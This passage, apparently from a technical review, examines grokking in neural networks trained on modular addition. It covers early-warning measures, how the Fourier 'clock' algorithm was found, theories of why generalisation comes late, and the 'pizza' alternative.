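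A test would also need enough networks that never grok. If an alarm doesn't go off in any of 12 such networks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 such networks with no false alarms. The ten or so seeds common in this literature are too few, even if none of those runs grok.

Each measure would have to forecast the jump better than simpler alternatives, such as the size of the weights or the average grokking time of earlier runs, before we could conclude that its more elaborate calculation adds anything.

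Finally, the test should include training recipes that the forecaster hasn't seen. In Howe's digit-recognition runs, an alarm based on the size of the weights worked well until the experimenter held that size fixed. Its median warning then fell to zero. The combination of signals with the fewest false alarms also failed, because it used weight size to rule out false alarms. Howe recovered 12,400 steps of warning by pairing a measure of what the network had learned with a range of weight sizes in which earlier research on the mechanism had shown that generalisation is possible. Howe didn't fit that range to the runs.

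## Could signs of the transition have led anyone to the Fourier algorithm?

The jump gave researchers a reason to look inside the network, and they did. Power and colleagues plotted the weights of networks that had generalised and saw a circle. But researchers could get the idea that the network uses waves only from patterns inside it or from the mathematics of the task, not from the jump or the general-purpose warning signs.

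In the main run, the patterns appeared at least 2,000 epochs before test accuracy rose. Someone could therefore have found the algorithm before then, although there is no record that anyone did.

### When, where and what

Most known signals indicate when something changes in a network, but not where it changes or what the network is computing.

| Signal | What it can tell an analyst |
|---|---|
| Test accuracy, LLC, commutator defect, spectral entropy | When something changes |
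| Size of each weight matrix | When, and roughly where |
| Circle in the embeddings | How the network arranges the numbers |
| Repeating patterns in heatmaps | That the network uses periodic functions, and in which parts |
| Gini coefficient, Fourier Frequency Density | When waves take over, for someone already looking for waves |
| Excluded loss, restricted loss | How far the network relies on an algorithm the analyst already knows |

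The LLC is slightly more informative than the table suggests. It grows in proportion to p, which may indicate that the network has learned a compact rule, but many rules besides the Fourier algorithm are compact.

There is a general reason why signals of timing can't lead to the Fourier algorithm. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that shuffling the numbers' labels makes the task no easier or harder to learn from random starting weights. Their proof is for a network with one hidden layer, but they note that the result holds broadly.

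Suppose an experimenter replaces the numbers 0 to 112 with randomly assigned secret code names. Across many runs, the jump in test accuracy comes at the same times as before and the weights have the same sizes, so a training curve contains no information about the order of the numbers. But an analyst who lists the code names alphabetically and applies a Fourier transform finds no key frequencies, because the waves are simple only when the numbers are in the right order.

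An analyst could recover a usable order by reading the code names off around the circle, because the arrangement of the points doesn't depend on their names. For multiplication, where Nguyen had to sort the numbers by their discrete logarithms, each number around such a circle should be a constant multiple of the one before.

### The first circle

In January 2022, Power and colleagues published a plot of the output-layer weights from a network trained on modular addition. The output layer has a row of weights for each possible answer. They projected these rows into two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar rows close together. The answers formed a ring in which neighbours differed by 8. Only some of their networks showed clear structure of this kind, and it was more apparent in those trained with weight decay.

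With hindsight, the steps of 8 point to a frequency. For a wave of frequency k, adding 8 to a number moves it 8k/p of the way around a circle, so the two numbers sit side by side if 8k/p is close to a whole number. Power and colleagues used p = 97, so frequency 12 fits, because 8 × 12 = 96. If the ring came from a single wave, someone could have read one of the network's frequencies off the plot seven months before Nanda and Lieberum's post.

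Power and colleagues instead interpreted the pattern as a tendency to organise the numbers by their remainders. They also suggested that such plots might one day help people gain intuitions about unfamiliar mathematical objects, which is close to the idea of learning an algorithm from a network.

In May 2022, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, connected the ring to the transition. They plotted a transformer's input embeddings along the two directions of greatest variation. After 1,000 steps, the network had memorised its training examples but got only 10% of unseen ones right, and the plot showed no ring. After 20,000 steps, it got all the unseen examples right and the ring had appeared. They concluded that generalisation coincides with the appearance of structure in the embeddings.

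The ring of embeddings was the strongest published clue before the reverse-engineering. It suggested that the network had learned to represent the numbers as a cycle, but not how it combined two positions on the ring to get an answer. One way is to add their angles, as the Fourier multiplication algorithm does. Another is to find the midpoint between the two positions, which is enough to determine the answer in Liu and colleagues' smaller models, where the two embeddings are added. Both methods start from the same ring, so the ring alone couldn't show which one a network used.

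A single circle is also only part of the mechanism. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, removed all but a few circles from trained networks. The networks couldn't do modular addition with only one circle left. The loss was still considerable with two and close to zero with three.

Nanda later used the algorithm to explain the ring as a cosine plotted against a sine. His own network would not have provided the clue, because the same kind of plot showed no ring.

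### Liu and colleagues' theory of structure

Liu and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well a network has organised its embeddings, defined for ordinary rather than modular addition. Their small model adds the embeddings of its two inputs, E_i + E_j, and a decoder turns the result into an answer. If E_5 + E_9 equals E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same input for both problems. Once it has learned that 6 + 8 is 14, it will also get 5 + 9 right, even if 5 + 9 was never in the training set.

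Four embeddings related in this way form a parallelogram. The representation quality index (RQI) is the share of the possible parallelograms that actually exist in the embeddings:

RQI = (parallelograms found) / (parallelograms possible when i + j = m + n).

The representation quality index (RQI) is 1 if the numbers' embeddings are evenly spaced along a line and almost certainly 0 if they are random. In one example, a network with an RQI of 0 got 10% of unseen questions right, while one with an RQI of 0.6 got 90% right.

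Computing the RQI requires knowing the rule the network is supposed to learn, but not how a trained network carries it out. Researchers can therefore use it before anyone has reverse-engineered a trained network.

Their theory uses the training set to predict when structure will form. Suppose the set contains both 5 + 9 and 6 + 8, and the decoder gives different answers to different inputs. The network can then get both right only if the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8. Each such pair of examples acts like a spring, pulling four embeddings towards a parallelogram. If there are enough pairs, only an evenly spaced line satisfies them all; otherwise, other arrangements do too, and the network may not generalise. For the numbers 0 to 9, the predicted threshold was about 40% of the addition table, which matched experiments.

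The theory also predicts how long this takes. The slowest part of the disorder shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every

1/(λη) steps,

where η is the learning rate and λ, the "grokking rate", depends on which examples are in the training set. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, that is 10,000 steps. One can calculate λ before training begins. Real networks followed the predicted trend, with more data leading to faster learning, although the exact times differed.

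Liu and colleagues could forecast when structure would appear without knowing the Fourier algorithm, but they had to specify the structure themselves. They knew that equal sums should produce parallelograms, and they used the theory to predict when the parallelograms would appear. The theory can't be used to discover a kind of structure that nobody has thought of.

The RQI also does not carry over directly to modular addition. On a clock face, 2 + 2, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 11 + 5 all come to 4. If each hour is an arrow of length 1 from the centre, the sums of the arrows in these pairs have lengths 2, 1.73, 1 and 0. The sums of the embeddings differ even though the answers are the same, so a perfect ring would fail the parallelogram test. Liu and colleagues recognise this limitation. They write that a decoder can give the same answer across a whole "pizza slice" of positions, in which case ordinary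 distance is the wrong way to compare them.

### An analyst at epoch 9,000

Suppose that an analyst in 2021, before anyone had published on grokking, has the checkpoints from the main run up to epoch 9,000. Training accuracy reached 100% long ago, and the network still fails on unseen questions. The analyst could see several things without any theory of how the network works:

- The total size of the weights has been falling for thousands of epochs, although the training loss has hardly changed.
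- The weight matrices on either side of the neurons have shrunk back to the size of the others.
- Heatmaps of the neurons' outputs probably show repeating stripes, blurred by whatever the network has memorised.

The last item is an inference from what a Fourier transform would show. Nanda and Lieberum found that the embedding was already concentrating on a few frequencies by epoch 7,000, and the rise in excluded loss shows that the network's answers already depended on waves in a + b.

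Other networks show the same early structure. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a two-layer network trained on 75% of the addition table modulo 23. By step 2,200, when the network finished memorising, a leading frequency had started to emerge in its neurons. The network then got unseen questions right only if their mirror image was in the training set, such as 5 + 3 when it had been trained on 3 + 5. Most of the real improvement came between step 2,200 and about step 10,000.

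Some of the evidence that researchers now cite would not have been available to the analyst. Eric Michaud, who co-wrote the papers by Liu and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, took the two main directions of a finished embedding and plotted the starting embedding along them. Nanda wrote in a comment under the August post that the starting points were already "pretty circle-y". He called this his favourite evidence that training strengthens something present from the start, but added that it is hard to tell this apart from a pattern that arises by chance in the first 200 steps or so.

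Michaud's plot requires the finished network, which supplies the directions. Searching the starting weights for circles wouldn't show which ones the network will use. Ding and colleagues point out that if each number's embedding has at least p entries, a random table almost certainly contains a perfect circle at every frequency when projected onto the right directions. The main network has 128 entries per number and p = 113, so an analyst could find all 56 circles before training began.

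Stripes in a heatmap would lead the analyst to try a Fourier transform at epoch 9,000, as they did for Nanda. The task itself might too, because modular addition is cyclic and the Fourier transform is the standard tool for cyclic patterns. The falling weights would not, since they would fall in much the same way if the numbers were replaced with arbitrary labels. An analyst with neither idea could still find the few directions in which the embeddings vary most and plot them in pairs. In one of Ding and colleagues' networks, only ten such directions mattered, and some of the plots looked roughly like circles.

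The analyst could then test the idea before the jump by keeping only the strongest waves in the network's outputs and checking whether accuracy on unseen questions improves. This kind of filtering worked for Nanda and colleagues with the final frequencies, and the strongest ones at epoch 9,000 would probably have been similar. If the filtered network correctly answered questions that the complete one got wrong, that would be strong evidence that memorised noise was hiding a general method.

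The harder problem is motivation, because in 2021 a network with perfect training accuracy and very low test accuracy would have looked like an ordinary failure, and few people would spend weeks reverse-engineering one. An early-warning measure could have given an analyst a reason to examine the checkpoint by showing that the network was still changing in a way that failed networks do not, but the analyst would still have had to work out how it worked. Anyone who already knew about grokking would do better to wait for the final network, where the patterns are cleaner. Some networks also learn the same algorithm without any delay, so an analyst could have found it without seeing a jump in test accuracy.

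### Starting from the task

Someone might also find the algorithm without examining a trained network, by working out which weights would solve modular addition. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives such weights for a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs.

Each neuron is assigned a frequency w and receives the sum of two waves, cos A + cos B, where A = wa + φ_a and B = wb + φ_b. Squaring the sum gives

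(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The useful term is cos(A + B), which depends on a + b. The output weight for answer c is another wave, cos(wc + φ_c), and multiplying the two produces

½ cos(w(a + b − c) + φ_a + φ_b − φ_c).

If φ_c = φ_a + φ_b, the phases in this term cancel, so it is largest at the right answer for every neuron. The other terms keep their phases, which vary from neuron to neuron when φ_a and φ_b are random, so those terms mostly cancel when summed over neurons.

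With N neurons, the right answer therefore gets a score of about N/2, while the leftover terms add up to about √N. With 100 neurons, the score is about 50 and the leftover terms about 10. With 2,500, they are about 1,250 and 50. Gromov found that accuracy improves with more neurons. Trained networks needed fewer neurons than the formula to reach perfect accuracy, because training can produce phases that work better than random ones.

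Researchers disagree about how closely trained networks match these weights. Gromov reports that the phases in trained networks nearly satisfy the cancellation rule. Mohamadi and colleagues say in a footnote that, in their experience, gradient descent didn't seem to find this solution. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which Gromov co-wrote, also found qualitatively similar weights in networks that add four numbers modulo 11. The best independent support for the cancellation rule comes from *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. In its networks, both inputs share the same weights, so the rule requires the output phase to be twice the input phase, as it is in the trained neurons.

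Gromov also used the explicit solution to define a progress measure, the inverse participation ratio. It is the sum of the fourth powers of a neuron's Fourier components, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. A neuron with a single component scores 1, and one with 97 equal components scores about 0.01. The average rose slowly from the start of training and much faster around the jump. This shows that a known algorithm can lead to a progress measure even if the algorithm came from a formula rather than a trained network.

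The algebra can be done without a trained network, but Gromov's work was not independent of the reverse-engineering. It appeared in January 2023, shortly before the full paper by Nanda and colleagues, and it cites Nanda and Lieberum's post from August 2022. Gromov doesn't describe how the solution came about, so we can't tell how much the post contributed.

Gromov's difficulty with multiplication suggests that getting from the task to the algorithm is less obvious than it looks in hindsight. His paper reports no explicit solution for multiplication, although Power and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that renaming the nonzero numbers turns multiplication into addition. The same renaming would have turned Gromov's formula for addition into one for multiplication, with zero handled separately.

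### The margin argument

Even if a formula solves the task, training may find a different one. In November 2023, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues addressed this in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* by asking which weights give the widest margin for their size. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. Once a network gets its training examples right, it can reduce the loss further by widening this gap. The comparison accounts for size because larger weights would easily widen the gap.

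*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates their theorem for two-layer networks with squaring neurons. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113) and the largest possible margin on the whole addition table, then every neuron is a wave of a single frequency, the phases obey the same rule as in Gromov's solution, and the network uses every frequency at least once.

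The theorem derives waves from the task and the network's design, without using trained weights. It also fits the simpler network that Nanda and Lieberum examined, which had no attention and used every available frequency. It doesn't explain why their transformer used only five frequencies.

The theory uses neurons that square their inputs, whereas neurons in real networks usually replace negative values with zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tested how much this difference matters by training a network with ordinary neurons and then changing the neurons' function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring but fell to about 4% with cubing, which is chance for p = 23. The learned weights therefore rely on a feature of ordinary neurons that squaring shares, so the theory is relevant to real networks. The theorem still depends on having the whole table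 and on an unusual way of measuring the size of the weights.

Morwani and colleagues weren't working independently of the reverse-engineering either. In a later review of the August post, Nanda lists their paper among those that substantially build on, or were informed by, his results. Two of its five authors, Benjamin Edelman and Sham Kakade, had also worked on the sparse-parity paper of July 2022, in which a theory of training led to a progress measure without any reverse-engineering. The group thus had the interest and skills to approach modular addition from theory, but their result appeared 15 months after the algorithm.

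| Date | Work | Starting point | Result | Was the algorithm already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Power and colleagues | Output weights of networks that generalise | A ring | No |
| May 2022 | Liu and colleagues | Embeddings before and after the jump | A ring, and a theory of structure for ordinary addition | No |
| August 2022 | Nanda and Lieberum | Periodic patterns in a finished network | The algorithm | First published here |
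| January 2023 | Gromov | The task and a simple network | Explicit weights | Yes, and cited |
| November 2023 | Morwani and colleagues | The task and the largest margin | Proof that the best weights are waves | Yes, and Nanda lists the paper as building on or informed by his results |

The dates don't show that the theorists needed the reverse-engineering. The algebra in Gromov's solution is elementary, and Nanda's friend who reached the algorithm independently may have worked it out from the task. But an answer is much easier to prove right once it is public, so neither theory paper is evidence that somebody would have found the algorithm without Nanda.

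### Could anyone name the key frequencies in advance?

Someone who knows the algorithm still needs a network's key frequencies to compute restricted loss. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a neuron comes to specialise in one frequency, so it may be possible to predict which frequencies neurons will specialise in.

A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. At each one, the input weights form a wave of size α and phase φ, and the output weights form a wave of size β and phase ψ. The mismatch D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the phases are from the rule they will eventually obey. While the weights are small, the sizes change at approximately these rates:

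dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D.

Meanwhile, D moves towards zero. If two frequencies start at the same size, one with no mismatch and the other with a mismatch of 60 degrees, the first initially grows twice as fast, because cos 60° is 0.5. Larger waves also grow faster, so the gap widens until the first frequency dominates the neuron. A wave with a mismatch of more than 90 degrees shrinks at first.

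The paper proves that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch wins with high probability. In experiments, frequencies that started larger were also more likely to win. For a single neuron in this kind of network, one could therefore often predict the winning frequency before training. A companion article states that the random starting weights entirely determine the final network.

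That claim is weaker than it sounds. In the main experiment, every update used the whole training set, so the starting weights and the training set determined everything that followed, including the key frequencies. But the result is hard to work out without running the training.

The theory also doesn't address how a network selects a small set of key frequencies, which is the choice that matters for restricted loss. In its networks, different neurons specialise in different frequencies and together use all 11 available at p = 23. With 128 neurons of fixed size, a solution using all 11 frequencies had a loss of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 0.03 for one using four. In a transformer, however, all the neurons use the same embedding table, so frequencies compete across the whole network. The proofs cover squaring neurons trained on the whole addition table, with no attention and no weight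 decay.

Ding and colleagues studied a network closer to that situation, with a shared embedding table and weight decay. For p = 59, usually three to five of the 29 frequencies survived. They trained each of ten starting embeddings 50 times, changing the rest of the network and the training set each time. Frequencies that started out stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When they made one frequency much stronger than the others before training, it survived almost every time.

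Prediction was less successful in ordinary runs. Ding and colleagues classified each frequency as a survivor or not from its starting strength and its growth over the first four steps, and they were right 83.8% of the time. Unless they balanced the two groups first, their classifier did no better than predicting that every frequency would die out, which would be right 83–90% of the time because so few survive. The same embedding also led to different survivors in different runs, so nobody could predict the survivors from the embedding alone. In some runs, frequencies that Ding and colleagues had set almost to zero grew back.

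An analyst who knew about the waves could more easily have waited until epoch 7,000 and used the strongest frequencies in the embedding to compute a provisional restricted loss. That was more than 2,000 epochs before the jump, though the list of frequencies might have needed correcting later.

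## How much of the explanation of grokking depends on knowing the algorithm?

Researchers can explain why test accuracy jumps late without knowing the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Some of the best evidence about the delay comes from experiments that measured only accuracy. But researchers needed the algorithm to find out what the network was doing while its test accuracy stayed flat. Later work has revised the description of the algorithm, which raises the question of whether measures based on the first version are still valid.

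### Progress on the plateau

The simplest account of the delay is that the network finds a general solution by luck. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022 that training may be a random walk among the weight settings that fit the training examples. The network would drift among them, getting no closer to the rule, until it happened to reach one that generalises. The accuracy curve doesn't rule this out, because such a walk could also produce a flat line followed by a jump.

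The timing of the jump could rule out a search with no memory, but only over many runs. Such a search has the same chance of success in every epoch, so if it takes 10,000 epochs on average, about one run in ten should succeed within the first 1,000. Nanda and colleagues saw no such early success in five runs, but a memoryless search would give the same result about 61% of the time. Rejecting it at the usual 5% level would take about 30 runs without an early success.

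The progress measures provide stronger evidence from a single run, because a network that was only drifting at random would be unlikely to rely increasingly on the same five frequencies for thousands of epochs. The main run also lacked the usual source of randomness, since every update used the whole training set.

The total size of the weights fell over the same period, which anyone could have seen without knowing the algorithm. This suggests that the network was changing steadily, but it doesn't show what the network was changing into, because the weights would also shrink if the network were only storing its lookup table more efficiently.

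Researchers also needed to know the algorithm to separate the growth of the generalising circuit from the removal of memorised answers. Test accuracy depends on both processes, and the weights shrink during both, so neither test accuracy nor weight size could have shown that the jump in accuracy happens during the removal, called the cleanup phase.

### Competition between circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, treat the delay as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Larger logits reduce the training loss and smaller weights reduce the weight decay penalty, so training eventually favours the more efficient circuit. Grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

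They tested whether these conditions are enough to produce grokking with a simulation that contains no waves. It combines two lookup tables: a generalising table that is right on every question, and another that is right on the training examples but confidently wrong on the rest. Training changes only how strongly each table contributes. The simulation grokked when the generalising table needed less weight but strengthened more slowly. When it needed more weight, test loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened equally fast, there was no delay. They set the difference in speed by hand, so the simulation can't show why real networks learn the generalising circuit slowly.

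The theory also predicts that the amount of training data determines which circuit weight decay favours. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, whereas a generalising circuit already gives the right answer for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a certain logit takes a weight total of 60 in the generalising circuit and 0.05 per example in the memorising circuit. With 3,830 examples, as in Nanda and colleagues' main run, the memorising circuit needs about 190, so weight decay favours the generalising circuit. With 600 examples, the memorising circuit needs only 30, so weight decay favours it instead. The two totals are equal at 1,200 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

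It follows that a network should stop generalising if enough of its training data is removed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table modulo 113, then continued training them on a small part of it. The smaller dataset contained no new examples, but below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to almost zero, which they named "ungrokking". The theory also implies that this critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because weight decay penalises both circuits in the same way. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. The collapse also occurred on many other tasks.

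Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up using both. To look for such cases, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples (12–16% of the table). At least six clearly showed "semi-grokking", a late rise to only partial test accuracy (83% in one example). Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs or rose in several steps. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory would also have been consistent with each network settling entirely on one circuit.

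Someone who had never looked inside a network could have run both experiments. Varma and colleagues relied on the Fourier algorithm elsewhere. To measure the efficiency of generalising circuits, they needed networks that had memorised almost nothing, so they checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric terms. They also cite Nanda and colleagues as evidence for two of the theory's assumptions, that a generalising circuit exists and that it develops slowly. The theory's surprising predictions came from the argument about data rather than from the algorithm.

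The main gap in the theory is that it depends on weight decay, yet Power and colleagues' division run grokked without any. Varma and colleagues speculate that training itself also favors efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. That would explain why weaker weight decay usually means a longer delay, but they didn't test the idea.

### Weight size and the learning rate

Ziming Liu and colleagues later proposed that a network generalises when the size of its weights is within a favourable range, the "Goldilocks zone". If the weights start out too large, the network memorises quickly but generalises only after weight decay has shrunk them. In Varma and colleagues' account, the generalising circuit forms first, and weight decay can then shrink the weights because that circuit works with smaller ones.

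Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, separated the effect of weight size itself from its effect on the effective learning rate, which is the ratio of the learning rate to the size of the weights. With optimisers such as AdamW, the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate, so a given update changes a network with small weights proportionally more. At a learning rate of 0.001, the effective learning rate is 0.00002 for weights of total size 50 and 0.00004 for weights of total size 25. Weight decay might therefore speed up grokking just by shrinking the weights, which makes each update proportionally larger.

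To test this, they trained transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 117 and repeatedly rescaled the weights to keep their total size roughly constant. These networks generalised quickly and consistently. Networks whose weights could change size needed strong weight decay to do the same. The weights therefore don't have to shrink for a network to grok.

A high effective learning rate wasn't always enough for generalisation either. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, the networks whose weight size was held constant failed to generalise at all. The rescaled signals made attention concentrate too sharply, and the networks recovered once weight decay could shrink the scale of those signals.

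Lyle and colleagues could control when grokking happened without using anything about the waves or angles in the network's algorithm. They held the learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 changed which neurons were active on which examples, and test accuracy rose soon afterwards. Raising it to 0.001 changed little and didn't lead to grokking.

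### From fixed features to learned ones

A related account explains why networks fail at first. Early in training, the weights of a large network may move so little that it behaves like a linear model. It can change how much it relies on the random features it started with, but it can't build new ones. Researchers call this the lazy stage. The features change in a later stage, which they call rich.

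Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a lazy network, whose features barely change during training, can't generalise on modular addition unless it is trained on at least a fixed share of the addition table, however large the modulus. Their proof uses the fact that relabelling the numbers makes the task no easier or harder for such a network. Its random starting features suit the true order of the numbers no better than any other order, so they would have to work for every relabelled version of the table at once.

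They also proved that networks that fit their training examples with small enough weights can generalise from a much smaller share of the table. That share shrinks in proportion to 1/p^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so it roughly halves when p grows eightfold. In their experiments, the features hardly changed until the network had fitted the training set, and then changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights removed the delay.

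This explains the failure and the later success without describing the features the network eventually learns. Knowing a solution still helps with the second proof, which must show that a network with small weights can solve the task.

### Evenly spaced embeddings

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, go further and argue that Fourier measures are needlessly complicated. In their account, weight decay spaces the embeddings of the numbers evenly, and the choice of training examples determines how high test accuracy can then go. They suggest that earlier progress measures worked because they indirectly captured this even spacing. Their replacement, main embedding diff (MED), is the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers:

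MED = (1/p) Σ ‖E_(i+1) − E_i‖,

where the sum runs once round the clock. They report that MED and test loss change almost identically. That makes MED easy to use, but a measure that moves together with test loss can't give early warning of the jump.

MED also uses more knowledge of the task than it seems to, because computing it requires knowing which numbers are neighbours. Its value depends on which frequencies a network learns. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring numbers are 2 sin(πk/p) apart at frequency k. With p = 113, that is 0.056 at frequency 1 and almost 2 at frequency 56, although the numbers are evenly spaced in both cases. MED also halves if all the embeddings shrink by half, so it may partly reflect weight size.

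According to the theory, a network that has mastered the task also has nearly the same E_a + E_b for all pairs with the same answer. As with Liu and colleagues' parallelogram condition, a perfect ring of embeddings meets this condition only if "nearly" allows large differences.

Gu and colleagues also say that the inputs of a test question must be numerically close to those of training examples with the same answer. Relabelling the numbers shows that this can't be the right measure of distance in general. Multiplying every number in a training set by 5, modulo p, gives another set of correct additions, and by the symmetry that Mohamadi and colleagues proved, a network should learn equally well from it. But inputs that were one apart are now five apart. Coverage of the table may well matter, but the measure of distance needs to reflect how the network arranges the numbers.

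The accounts compare as follows.

| Account | Why generalisation is late | What it uses from inside the network or the task |
|---|---|---|
| Three phases | Memorised answers hide the circuit until cleanup | The algorithm and the key frequencies |
| Circuit efficiency | The more efficient circuit is slower to learn | Nothing for ungrokking and semi-grokking, trigonometric terms for measuring efficiency |
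| Effective learning rate | Updates are too small, relative to the weights, to change the features | How much the neurons' activity changes |
| Lazy to rich | The starting features can't express the rule | The symmetry of the task |
| Even spacing | Weight decay takes time to space out the embeddings | The order of the numbers |

Some of these accounts are compatible. A network could start with fixed features, leave that stage sooner at a higher effective learning rate, and then shift towards the more efficient circuit. The three phases describe how one such network changed, and the other accounts are possible explanations for such changes.

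### The algorithm without the delay

The algorithm alone does not cause the delay, because networks can learn the algorithm without grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did so when trained on 60% or more of the addition table. Training on the whole table, as in the main experiments of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also produces Fourier features, but it leaves no unseen questions on which a delay could appear.

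In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained simple networks without attention on 70% of the addition table modulo 113 and varied only the size of the starting weights. They counted a run as grokking if the delay was longer than the time the network took to fit its training examples. Larger starting weights produced grokking, and smaller ones ordinary learning.

The networks learned Fourier features whether or not they grokked. Manning-Coe and colleagues used Gromov's inverse participation ratio, which is 0.5 for a neuron that splits its weights equally between the cosine and sine of one frequency. The average was 0.43 with grokking and 0.53 without. This shows that the neurons specialised to a similar degree, but not that the networks combined them in the same way. Nanda and colleagues' finding is stronger on that point because they repeated their analysis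 of the algorithm.

The networks did differ in how compactly they stored their features. In networks trained with small starting weights and stronger weight decay, Manning-Coe and colleagues could delete 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, five times the compression they achieved in networks that had grokked. The Fourier structure was starting to break down in these extreme cases. The path a network takes through training can therefore affect the final network even when the features are of the same kind.

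Networks also grok on tasks where this algorithm has no role. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained networks to classify snapshots of a simulated magnet as ordered or disordered. The networks grokked when their starting weights were large, and they learned to compute the magnet's energy whether or not they grokked. The researchers found no sign that the network was developing during the plateau, though they had to design their measures by hand and may have missed something. Still, the steady hidden progress in modular addition may not be typical of grokking.

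### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can solve modular addition in more than one way. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock. For each frequency, it scores an answer c by

clock: cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pizza algorithm also starts with the numbers on a circle, but it averages the positions of a and b. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all come to 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 4 both lie towards 2 o'clock, while the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8 o'clock. All the pairs with answer 4 have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, so the network has to determine which pair of opposite slices a midpoint falls into.

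*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) writes the midpoint as

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The neurons then double the angle, which makes opposite directions coincide, and the network scores each answer by

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 1 when a and b are equal and close to 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle, in which case the midpoint gives almost no information about the answer.

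The clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on a and b, and attention can do this. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared ordinary transformers with ones whose attention was fixed, both trained on addition modulo 59. With fixed attention, the logits for correct answers depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

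The pizza network depended on having several circles. It got only 32.8% of questions right with a single circle and 91.4% with three. More circles help because pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got every question right with three circles.

### What restricted loss keeps

Restricted loss keeps the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. A clock's output consists entirely of these, but a pizza's doesn't. Writing the pizza's extra factor as a sum of waves in a − b and multiplying out gives

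0.64 cos(w(a + b − c)) + 0.21 [cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c))] + smaller terms.

Only the first term is a wave in a + b, so restricted loss excludes the rest. The excluded terms mostly favour the answers 2a and 2b, which are wrong unless a and b are equal.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the same false peaks in a network whose neurons square their inputs. Once the other terms from its many neurons cancel, the network multiplies the clock's score by the square of the pizza's factor. If it uses every frequency equally, the scores for 2a and 2b rise half as far above the remaining scores as the right answer's does. With p = 23, in suitable units, the right answer scores 10.5, the two false peaks 4.75 and everything else −1. Keeping only the waves in a + b would give the right answer 11 and every other answer −0.5, doubling the right answer's lead over the next-highest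 score from 5.75 to 11.5.

The table shows how much of the variation in the output restricted loss keeps in each version.

| Version | Factor multiplying the clock's score | Share of variation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 100% |
| Pizza | Distance of the midpoint from the centre | 81% |
| Squaring neurons | Square of that distance | 67% |

The filtering in restricted loss therefore turns a pizza into a weaker clock and removes the pizza's main weakness, which is its low score for the right answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle. For example, with p = 59, frequency 1, and inputs 29 apart, the complete pizza gives the right answer a score of 0.03, while the filtered version gives it 0.64, the same as for any other pair. In a pizza network with few circles, restricted loss could be low while the network still got many nearly opposite pairs wrong, so anyone using it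 to judge how far the circuit had developed would be too optimistic.

Excluded loss is safer to use when the algorithm is unknown. Suppose a network uses the pizza algorithm, and the waves in a + b at one frequency are removed from its output. The correct answer's remaining score at that frequency is between −0.64 and 0.36, depending on a and b, and averages zero. The network can no longer rely on that frequency to find the answer, so excluded loss would still show how much the network depends on its circuit.

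By the same calculation, the output of Nanda and colleagues' main network is much closer to a clock's than to a pizza's. A sum of clock-style cosines should explain about 81% of the variation in a pure pizza network's logits, but it explained 95% in theirs.

### One method behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways to carry out a single, more general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 14 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and several leave remainder 4 when divided by 5, but only 14 does both.

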